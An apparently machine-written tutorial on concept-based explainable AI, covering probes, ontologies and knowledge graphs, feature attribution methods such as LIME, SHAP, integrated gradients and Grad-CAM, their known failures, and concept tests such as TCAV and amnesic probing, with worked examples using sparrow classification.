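# Explaining AI models through concepts: interpretable models, ontologies and knowledge graphs

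## What is a concept, and when does a model use one?

Explainable AI tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. Many of its methods explain a prediction by scoring parts of the raw input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a text. Concept-based methods instead use properties that people already have names for, such as a texture, a shape or a body part.

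Classifying sparrows shows how a concept-based explanation differs from a feature attribution. Beginners can easily confuse two North American species, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) used six visible properties to tell them apart in an experiment on how people work with concept-based models. A yellow eyebrow, a yellow chest and plain sides point to Le Conte's sparrow, while a crested head, a white throat and a striped chest point to the Savannah sparrow. A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its part in one prediction. If a classifier labelled a photograph "Savannah sparrow", the attribution would highlight the pixels that mattered, perhaps a patch on the front of the bird. The viewer would still have to work out whether the stripes, the colour or the outline of that patch counted.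 A concept-based explanation would name the property the classifier detected, a striped chest. This is easier to read, but it is also a stronger claim, and much of the difficulty of the subject is in establishing that such claims are true.

### Models and concepts as functions

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, provide a notation that fits most of the methods in the field. A model is a function *f* from inputs to outputs, and it splits into two steps:

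*f*(*x*) = *g*(*h*(*x*)).

The first step, *h*, turns the input *x* into a *representation*, the numbers that the model computes at an inner layer. The second step, *g*, the *prediction head*, turns the representation into the output, here the name of a species. The analyst chooses where to split the model into these two steps. A network with twelve layers can be split after any of them, and a finding about one layer may not hold at the next.

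A *concept* is a function *c* from inputs to the interval [0,1], where 0 means that a property is absent, 1 means that it is present, and values in between allow for degrees. For example, "striped chest" assigns 1 to photographs that show a striped chest and 0 to photographs that do not. This definition concerns only inputs. To connect a concept with a model, we need a second function *e*, which maps the model's representation *h*(*x*) of an input *x* to [0,1], and a check that *e*(*h*(*x*)) stays close to *c*(*x*) over many photographs. Usually *e* is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on labelled examples.

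In machine learning, "representation" means any inner state of a network, as defined above. Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that philosophers of cognitive science use the word in a stronger sense, for a state that stands for some property and thereby helps to explain what the system does. Every sparrow classifier has representations in the machine-learning sense, but whether any of them represents striped chests in the stronger sense is an empirical question.

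### Four claims in one sentence

"The model called this a Savannah sparrow because of its striped chest" contains at least four claims, and evidence for one of them is often mistaken for evidence for another:

- **Presence.** The concept is present in the input, so *c*(*x*) is close to 1.
- **Decodability.** A probe can recover the concept from the representation.
- **Use.** The prediction depends on the concept, so that changing its value, in the photograph or inside the model, changes the output.
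- **Naming.** The variable that carries the name "striped chest" responds to striped chests, and not to something that tends to accompany them.

In the field's standard test data, a concept can be labelled as present when the picture doesn't show it. The Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB) holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species, each annotated for 312 visual attributes. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) found these annotations noisy. Each came from a single crowdworker without birding expertise, and workers disagreed over whether a given belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species: if more than half of the crows have black wings in the data, every crow gets the label "black wings". They then kept the 112 attributes that the vote had assigned to at least ten species. They acknowledge that a species-wide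 label can be wrong when a body part is hidden or when birds of the same species differ by sex or age. Later work reused the processed labels, and *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) traces artefacts to this pooling. A Savannah sparrow photographed from behind still carries the label "striped chest", and a model that reports the stripes is scored as correct even though they aren't visible. The sparrow experiment avoided the problem by leaving out photographs in which the bird faced away or something covered its chest.

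Stripes on a bird's chest can be clearly visible in an image without being decodable from the model's representation. A classifier that only has to separate two species might use eyebrow colour, and its representation might then keep no information about the chest. Koh and colleagues measured something close to this on all 200 species. Linear probes trained on an ordinary bird classifier had an average error of 9.3 percent over the 112 attributes, compared with 3.1 to 3.4 percent for models trained to predict those attributes. The higher error does not prove that the information is missing, because a linear probe finds only what a weighted sum of the representation's numbers can extract, and the information may be present in another form.

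The opposite mistake, assuming that a model uses a concept because a probe can read it, is more common. Suppose a probe reads "striped chest" almost perfectly from the representation, but the prediction head uses only the eyebrow. The information about stripes is then what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the insides of networks, describes as left over from earlier processing. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to the same gap in neuroscience. Researchers can decode the category of an object a person is looking at from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it.

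Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that causal influence and decodability do not always occur together inside a vision model. They trained a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and keeps one vector for each patch plus one summary vector, to count black shapes on a grid, which it did with 100 percent accuracy. They then ran it on pairs of images, such as an image with two shapes and the same image with one shape removed. They copied a single vector from the first run into the second at a chosen layer and let the second run continue. If the answer changed from 1 to 2, the copied vector had influenced the prediction. Separately, they trained linear probes to read the count from the same kinds of vector.

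In the final layers, the probes predicted the count from the shapes' patches with more than 90 percent accuracy, but copying those patches did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes were much less accurate on such patches, but copying one could flip the answer. The probes predicted the count from the summary vector with over 90 percent accuracy by the middle layers, but copying that vector had an effect only in the final layers. These results held across 20 image pairs. The experiment used one small model and toy images, so it shows that a model can use information that probes decode poorly and not use information that they decode well, but not how often this happens in a classifier of real photographs.

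Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role. If changing a component changes the output, the component matters, but several accounts of what it does may fit the same result. For example, Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers the network is still moving information from the shapes' patches into the summary vector. They call this interpretation preliminary because the copying experiment alone does not rule out others.

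Naming is the hardest of the four claims to check. Suppose a sparrow model has an inner variable called "striped chest", which is high for every Savannah sparrow and low for every Le Conte's sparrow, and lowering it flips the prediction. The variable may still respond to the white throat. With two species and one set of labels per species, "striped chest", "white throat" and "crested head" have the same label on every training photograph, so the data can't show which one the variable tracks. If the photographers found most of their Savannah sparrows on fence posts, a variable that detects fence posts would also pass these tests. Koh and colleagues note in a footnote that a model relying on spurious correlations can score high concept accuracy when the validation data have the same skew. They also stress that their interventions change the model's predicted value for a concept, not the concept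 in reality. An edit that works therefore confirms that the variable matters but is no evidence that its name is right. Kůr and colleagues prove bounds on how well a set of concepts can reproduce a model's outputs, but they state that the meaning of the concepts needs separate evaluation.

Harding's philosophical analysis makes some of the same distinctions. Under this analysis, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information for its task, and if the pattern can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for a particular input. The first two conditions correspond to decodability and use above. Harding includes the third to explain errors. In Harding's example, a language model wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher proposes that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb.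 A sparrow model might likewise mistake the shadows of grass stems on a plain chest for stripes.

This criterion is disputed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to the first two but drops the third, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. The third condition is still useful to someone auditing a classifier, because without a standard of error they cannot tell a detector that misfired from one with the wrong name. If the variable's correct name is "dark parallel lines", then the variable made no mistake about the grass shadows, and whoever named it "striped chest" did.

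### Explaining a finished model, or building one to be read

There are two ways to get a concept-based explanation. A *post-hoc* explanation describes a model that is already trained, without changing it. For example, we can probe an ordinary sparrow classifier for striped chests, or train a simpler model to imitate the classifier and then read the simpler model. A model is *interpretable by design* when the parts a person reads are the parts that compute the prediction. For example, a concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts and then computes its output from them.

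The choice between a post-hoc method and a bottleneck model affects which of the four claims still need evidence. As Koh and colleagues observe, post-hoc methods rely on the network having learned the concept without being trained to do so, and they can fail when it has not. If a probe finds the concept, one must still show that the network uses it. In a bottleneck model, the photograph can influence the output only through the concept values, so one can test dependence directly by editing a value and recomputing the output. However, somebody has to supply the concepts, usually as labels on the training data. The design also doesn't ensure that a concept is named correctly, since a bottleneck could contain the fence-post detector as easily as any other network could.

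Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation covers one prediction ("this photograph got the label 'Savannah sparrow' because of the striped chest"), and a *global* one covers the whole model ("the model assigns the label 'Savannah sparrow' whenever it detects a striped chest and a white throat"). A local explanation can be accurate and still mislead anyone who generalises from it, because the next Savannah sparrow may get its label for a different reason.

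### Ontologies and knowledge graphs

So far the concepts have been a plain list of six phrases. An *ontology* is a formal vocabulary of classes and relations, together with axioms that constrain what they mean. A widely used family of languages for writing ontologies is *description logic*. Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, introduce it with a university in which every professor is a researcher with a tenured position. The same notation works for birds. Two class axioms come first:

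- SavannahSparrow ⊑ Sparrow ⊓ ∃hasPart.StripedChest (every Savannah sparrow is a sparrow that has a striped chest)
- Sparrow ⊑ Bird (every sparrow is a bird)

The sign ⊑ means "is a subclass of", ⊓ means "and", and ∃hasPart.StripedChest is the class of things with at least one part that is a striped chest. Two facts about individuals follow:

- SavannahSparrow(bird12) (bird 12 is a Savannah sparrow)
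- depicts(photo7, bird12) (photograph 7 depicts bird 12)

A reasoning program can derive a fifth line from these four. The first axiom implies that bird 12 is a sparrow and has a striped chest, and the second implies that it is a bird. Photograph 7 therefore belongs to the class ∃depicts.(Bird ⊓ ∃hasPart.StripedChest), the things that depict a bird with a striped chest. The example needs only "and" and "there is", so it can be written in EL, a lightweight description logic. Many biomedical ontologies use EL because its reasoning time grows only polynomially with the size of the ontology.

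A description such as ∃depicts.(Bird ⊓ ∃hasPart.StripedChest) is a *class expression*. We get a concept in the sense defined earlier by assigning 1 to every input in the class and 0 to the rest. (In description logic, "concept" refers to the class itself.) The derivation has the same problem as the CUB labels. It establishes that the bird has a striped chest, but photograph 7 may show only its back.

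A *knowledge graph* stores facts, such as "photo7, depicts, bird12", as entities joined by named relations. An ontology often organises the graph. Google popularised the term in 2012 with its Knowledge Graph. Large public examples include DBpedia, which takes its facts from the information boxes in Wikipedia articles, and ConceptNet, which combines several sources of everyday and linguistic knowledge.

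Such a vocabulary is better than a word list partly because it has levels of generality. The ontology places Savannah sparrows under sparrows and sparrows under birds, so an explanation can use a more general term for a casual visitor and a more specific one for an ornithologist. Confalonieri and Guizzardi count this among the main uses of ontologies in explanation. The vocabulary can also express relations. A list containing "striped", "chest" and "fence" doesn't show what is striped, whereas a class expression specifies that the bird has a striped chest.

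Concepts can also support inference. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe a method that probes an image classifier for the concepts "long train" and "freight train" and combines the results with an axiom to conclude that the picture shows a long freight train. They see concepts as a link between learning and reasoning because a reasoning program can draw further conclusions from the concepts detected in the network. But the network may never have computed anything that corresponds to those conclusions, and Lee and colleagues warn that what the probe detects may be only a correlation.

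The proposal to apply these resources to machine learning took shape around 2020. In *On the role of knowledge graphs in explainable AI*, Lécué (2020) went through ten areas of AI, from machine learning to robotics, and asked what an explanation would have to deliver in each and what a knowledge graph could contribute. Lécué objected that existing explanations of machine-learning models treat the data as flat and leave out context, and that saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, capture no semantics and depend on a human to interpret them. Most of the remedies in the paper were suggestions, and it listed integrating semantics into neural networks among the open challenges. In the same year, Tiddi, Lécué and Hitzler (2020) collected foundations and case studies in one volume, *Knowledge Graphs for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*. Two years later, there was enough work on combining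 knowledge graphs with machine learning for Tiddi and Schlobach (2022) to survey it in *Knowledge graphs as tools for explainable machine learning*.

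## What do feature attribution methods show?

Feature attribution methods produce the saliency maps that Lécué criticised, and they also score the words of a text or the columns of a table. To score the features of an input *x* to a model *f*, a method has to compare *x* with something else, such as a copy with one feature removed, a neutral reference image or a slightly altered input. Many of the failures described below result from the choice of comparison.

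### LIME and SHAP

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It imitates the model in the neighbourhood of one input with a surrogate simple enough to read. For a photograph of a sparrow, the procedure is:

1. Cut the photograph into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
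3. Run the model on every copy and record its score for "Savannah sparrow".
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear function *s* to the scores, using only a few patches.

The fit minimises the sum of π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *s*(*z*))² over all copies *z*, where π(*z*) is the weight from step 4. The coefficients of *s* are the explanation. For text, the features are words instead of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the words with the largest coefficients included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

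LIME's distance measure and weights are heuristic choices. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaced them with a principle from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a joint payoff among players. They called the resulting scores SHAP values. Suppose a model's score is 0 with no features, 4 with feature A alone, 2 with feature B alone and 10 with both. How much each feature adds depends on the order in which they arrive, so the Shapley value averages over all orders:

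| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4 | 6 |
| B, then A | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

A receives 6 points and B receives 4, for a total of 10. But A alone accounts for only 4 of those points and B alone for 2. The remaining 4 are a joint effect that appears only when both features are present. The calculation splits these points equally between A and B, so the attribution doesn't show the joint effect. A model with no joint effect, in which A is always worth 6 and B always worth 4, gets the same attribution. Yet removing B lowers the score by 6 in the first model and by 4 in the second.

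For *n* features, write *v*(*S*) for the score when only the features in the set *S* are present. The attribution to feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that do not contain *i*, and the factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* arrive before *i*. Lundberg and Lee show that only these scores have three properties together. The scores add up to the prediction (counting from a base value), missing features get zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. Exact computation needs a number of sets that doubles with every added feature. Their approximation, Kernel SHAP, is a regression like LIME's, with weights derived so that the fit recovers Shapley values.

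The formula does not define what it means for a feature to be absent, and most models cannot take an input with a missing value. SHAP averages the model's output over values that the absent features might have had. For example, a table could record the sparrow properties from the previous section as columns. If the calculation keeps "crested head" and removes "striped chest", it can take chest values from crested birds only, which are all striped in the two-species data. It can also take them from all birds, but then some of the inputs describe a crested bird with a plain chest, which never occurs in the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that the two procedures give the same scores only if the features are independent.

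### Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

For a neural network, a more direct method is to compute the gradient of the output with respect to a feature, which measures how fast the output changes as that feature changes slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows that the gradient can miss a feature's effect, using the one-feature function *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1, then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, although the feature has raised the output from 0 to 1.

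Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, starts from a baseline input *x*′, often a black image, and moves in a straight line to *x*, collecting the gradient on the way:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*xᵢ* − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*xᵢ* dα.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′). The attribution literature calls this property completeness, but it is unrelated to the completeness of a set of concepts.

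Shapley values have the same property but can give different attributions from integrated gradients. Take a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the entire output of 1 to the first number, which limits the result, while the Shapley calculation gives each number ½. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". They had also argued that integrated gradients were the only method of their kind to satisfy certain axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they prove new versions from other sets of axioms.

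Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) produces the coarse coloured heat maps that often accompany image classifiers. It applies to convolutional networks, whose inner layers consist of *feature maps*. Each feature map is a grid that records how strongly a learned pattern appears at each position of the image. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps *A*ₖ of the last convolutional layer and computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell. The average gradient over a map becomes that map's weight αₖ. The heat map is ReLU(Σ αₖ*A*ₖ), the weighted sum of the maps with negative values set to zero, which keeps only the positions that count in favour of the class. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, this grid had 14 by 14 cells, which they stretched over the image.

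### The case for attribution, and what a heat map leaves out

None of these methods requires anyone to decide in advance which concepts matter. This saves the kind of labelling work that went into CUB and lets them pick out features nobody expected. Someone listing concepts for religious newsgroup posts would hardly have thought of message headers, but LIME could find "Posting" because every word was a candidate.

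The model also does not have to be changed. An earlier heat-map method, CAM, required a particular architecture and retraining, which raised the network's classification error by about three percentage points in Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison. Grad-CAM avoids this loss. LIME and Kernel SHAP do not need access to the model's interior, so they work equally well on a neural network, a forest of decision trees or a service that returns only scores. These methods usually need little computation. Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and integrated gradients take 20 to 300 gradient computations. LIME was slower on large image models. In 2016, it took under three seconds to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees on a laptop, but about ten minutes to explain one by Google's Inception image network.

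A heat map shows the viewer a location. Selvaraju and colleagues report that when a network labelled a picture "tiger cat", their method, Grad-CAM, found the cat but left it unclear why the network chose that kind of cat. They therefore multiplied the heat map by a finer pixel map from a method called guided backpropagation, and the result showed stripes and pointed ears. Even then, as with the patch on the sparrow's chest, the viewer has to guess whether the network responded to the stripes themselves or to their colour or contrast.

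Some properties have no location in an image. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Greying out patches cannot explain this model, because the tone belongs to the whole image. The difficulty is smaller for tables, whose columns already have names such as "income". Some of the methods in the next section compute scores for concepts instead of pixels.

### Do the maps depend on the model?

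A saliency map can look convincing because it outlines the object, regardless of what the network has learned. To test for this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps at each stage. A map that describes what the network learned should change as the weights are replaced. They ran the test on an Inception network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and on smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothing.

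The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when random values replaced the network's learned weights. Guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but removes negative values as they pass back through the network, hardly changed even when no learned weights were left. Nor did its product with Grad-CAM, the combination that had revealed the tiger cat's stripes. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. A bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the rank correlation between the original and new scores fell to about zero when the comparison included their signs.

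In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 percent of them. Such a network has learned no real relation between images and classes. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake the integrated gradients maps for legitimate ones. They likened the methods that failed to an edge detector, which draws plausible outlines without any model.

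Defenders of these methods have questioned the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that when an image shows a digit on an empty background, a map can highlight only the digit, so a trained and a random network may rightly produce similar maps. They built tasks without this defect. In one, each image combined two photographs from different groups of classes, and only one photograph determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on this task, highlighting the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the random one.

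Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to how the randomisation test is scored in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Pure noise does very well on the test, because two noise maps never resemble each other. In a different test, which hides the highest-scoring regions and measures how far the prediction drops, guided backpropagation did better than gradients and integrated gradients. They also point out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers already ignore the surface of a lake, the lake should stay dark in the map even when the upper layers are randomised.

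These replies undermine the use of the test to rank methods, but they answer the original criticism of guided backpropagation less well. The argument about intact lower layers does not apply to the last stage, where all weights are random, and Yona and Greenfeld's argument applies only to images with one prominent object. They accept that an explanation should depend on the model, and regard the test as a necessary condition that may be too weak to separate good methods from bad. Researchers still use it as a necessary condition. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* applied it in 2025 to a new image classifier, whose maps changed considerably under randomisation.

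### Classifiers built to fool LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP explain a model by testing it on altered inputs, which often look unlike real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed how a dishonest developer could exploit this. They started with a classifier that used race alone to predict whether each of 6,172 Florida defendants in the COMPAS dataset would reoffend. They then trained a detector to distinguish real records from the artificial ones that LIME or SHAP generates. The finished system sent real records to the racist classifier and artificial ones to a harmless classifier that used an invented, irrelevant feature.

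The attack on LIME put the irrelevant feature first in the explanations for all held-out defendants, while the system's decisions on real records always matched the racist classifier's. The attack on SHAP removed race from first place for 84 percent of defendants, or 67 percent when the harmless classifier combined two irrelevant features. The system agreed with the racist classifier on 91 percent of real records. Slack and colleagues attribute SHAP's partial resistance to the requirement that its scores add up to the prediction, which tends to spread importance over several features. The attacks gave similar results on two other datasets, one on crime rates and one on credit.

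The attack has to be deliberate and needs a good detector, so it does not show that LIME or SHAP misdescribes ordinary models, but an auditor cannot assume good intent. The same weakness exists without an attacker, because any model may behave oddly on inputs unlike its training data, and both methods use such inputs to compute their scores. Filling in absent features from similar real records keeps the artificial inputs realistic, but the estimates this requires are hard to make, and other researchers have found that it can give high scores to features the model ignores. *SHLIME* (2025) combines LIME and SHAP to resist this attack.

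### What the scores do not determine

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that we cannot safely infer from a positive score that raising the feature would raise the output, or from a score of zero that the feature makes no difference, though people often read scores this way. The theorem covers methods with two properties, including SHAP and integrated gradients. The scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output, and if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score must depend only on its own function.

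The problem appears even in a model with one feature. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the functions *f*(*x*) = *x* and *f*(*x*) = 3*x* − 2*x*² both go from 0 to 1, so the feature gets a score of 1 in both. But at the input, the first function is rising with a slope of 1, while the second has passed its peak and is falling with a slope of −1. Someone therefore can't tell from the score whether raising the feature further would increase or decrease the model's output.

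Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this. For any behaviour near the input and any score, a moderately rich class of models, such as neural networks, contains a model that has both, because one can change the function far from the input until it gives that score. If a rule uses only the score to decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling, its guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two therefore add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

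This describes the worst case, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to ten percent of its range and checked whether the scores had predicted the change in output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME were sometimes much better on tables. No method did well on images, although the features there were single pixels, and few users want to know how changing one pixel would affect the output.

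SHAP and integrated gradients measure contributions relative to a baseline. The theorem does not imply that these contributions are computed wrongly; the error is to read them as predictions about the effects of small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a practical example, a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure. They recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. For instance, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect over 90 percent of the models that react to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too steeply.

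Correlated features can make feature attributions unreliable, even for simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail on very simple functions if the inputs contain one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups of features can succeed. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that, when features are correlated, no ranking can simultaneously reflect each individual model, stay the same when the model is retrained from a different random start, and put every pair of features in order. They checked the proof by computer. In a credit model, for example, income might be the most important feature in one training run and the ratio of debt to income in the next. They found such instability in 68 percent of 77 public datasets.

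One proposed solution is to average SHAP values over at least 25 separately trained models and report a tie between features whose order keeps changing between models. This suits a researcher who wants to know which features matter in the data. But a rejected loan applicant was judged by one particular model. Income may have counted for more in that model, and the average can hide this.

By 2026 the critics' findings had led more to demands for disclosure than to a search for one correct method. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of this disagreement to choices that studies leave unstated, such as the baseline or what counts as the absence of a feature, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025),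 in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, see a deeper disagreement in what the methods assume about explanations. In their reading, plain gradients presuppose that a complete explanation exists in the model, while integrated gradients can explain an input only relative to a reference point. If so, a single test of which method is right may have little meaning, and users have to start from the question they want answered.

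## How can one test whether a trained model uses a given concept?

A probe can show that a chosen concept is decodable from a trained model's representation, but not that the model uses it. Testing for use also requires involving the prediction head, which the methods below do in different ways.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, extended the probe into a method they called testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. To find out whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, one proceeds as follows:

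1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. They need not come from the model's training data.
2. Run all of them through the model up to a chosen layer and record the representations *h*(*x*).
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The *concept activation vector* *v* has length 1, stands at right angles to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped pictures.
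4. For each zebra picture, compute how fast the zebra score rises when the representation moves slightly along *v*. This sensitivity is the product ∇*g*(*h*(*x*)) · *v*, where *g* gives the score for "zebra".
5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which the sensitivity is positive. This share is the TCAV score.

Suppose the representation has only two numbers, *v* is (0.6, 0.8), and the class has four pictures with these gradients:

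| Gradient of the class score | Product with *v* |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| (0, −1) | −0.8 |
| (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.2 |

Three of the four products are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score depends only on the signs of the products, so a sensitivity of 0.2 counts as much as one of 1.4.

A score of 0.75 means little by itself, because even a random set of pictures yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of an image classifier, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test.

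A prediction head that computes 0.8*z*₁ − 0.6*z*₂ has the gradient (0.8, −0.6) for every picture, and the dot product of this gradient with *v* is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Moving along *v* therefore leaves the head's output unchanged, although a probe may separate striped from plain pictures perfectly along *v*. The TCAV score is 0, which is also the score of a concept that lowers the output for every picture. One has to look at the sensitivities themselves to distinguish an unused concept from one that counts against the class.

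Kim and colleagues tested TCAV in a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption at the bottom, and varied how often the caption matched the picture. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see which ones relied on the caption. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the image, while for cucumbers, what they relied on depended on how reliable the captions had been. The TCAV scores followed this pattern closely. Fifty people who saw saliency maps for two of the networks correctly identified whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 percent.

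They also applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. Doctors associate one form of microaneurysms, small bulges in the blood vessels, with grade 2, but it had a fairly high score for grade 1. This fitted the network's known error of often grading mild cases too high. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight.

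### When the vector stands for something else

A vector labelled "red" may also represent whatever usually accompanies red. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied this with artificial pictures of coloured and textured shapes. They trained one network on pictures in which all combinations were equally common, and another on pictures in which only triangles could be red. Both networks had to recognise striped triangles, so colour was irrelevant. In the first network, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. In the second, "red" also had a high score, because its vector had become similar to the vector for "triangle". Yet the second network recognised all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so it is unlikely to have relied on red.

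The answer can also change with the layer. In one of these networks, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although probes identified the shapes at both layers with over 93 percent accuracy. In a network trained on ImageNet photographs, results from different layers disagreed completely for only 2.1 percent of class-concept pairs, but considerably for 14 percent. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers and checking whether the vectors of related concepts are as similar as expected.

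They tried this advice on a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer. With random pictures as the negative examples, probes for clinical concepts such as irregular streaks were only 50 to 65 percent accurate. Pictures that experts had marked as lacking the concept raised the accuracy to 60 to 75 percent. Probes for rulers or dark corners in the picture, which are unrelated to the disease, reached 80 to 90 percent. A TCAV score for irregular streaks would therefore depend on a vector that barely separates pictures with streaks from pictures without them.

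Sometimes a probe fails because no flat boundary fits the concept. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras. If the four classes lie at the corners of a square, with tigers diagonally opposite zebras, a straight line can separate any one class from the rest, but no straight line can separate the two striped animals from the two plain ones. Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the linear probe with one that compares a representation with nearby examples, which can enclose several clusters. The part of the representation space that this probe labels "striped" is the *concept activation region*. Their TCAR score is the share of a class's images whose representations lie in this region.

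On the CUB bird photographs, TCAR scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of birds in each species that carry a given label, compared with 0.52 for TCAV. For example, TCAV linked American crows with yellow wings. But this comparison favours TCAR, because the share of labelled birds describes the data and not the model's use of the concept. The TCAR score does not involve the prediction head, so it is a better test of whether a concept can be decoded from the model's activations, but it does not test whether the model uses the concept.

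### Removing a concept from the representation

If a model uses a concept, its predictions should get worse when the concept is removed from its representations. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests this on BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. The method fits a linear probe to predict the concept from BERT's representations, subtracts from each representation its component along the probe's direction, and repeats this with a new probe on what remains until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common answer.

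In the two-number example, the representation (2, 1) has a component of length 2 along *v* = (0.6, 0.8), and subtracting 2*v* leaves (0.8, −0.6). A head that reads the direction *v* now outputs 0 instead of 2. The head from above, which reads only the direction (0.8, −0.6), still outputs 1.

Elazar and colleagues removed several grammatical properties from BERT's final representations. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT named the right word about 94 percent of the time:

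| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation (41 types) | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

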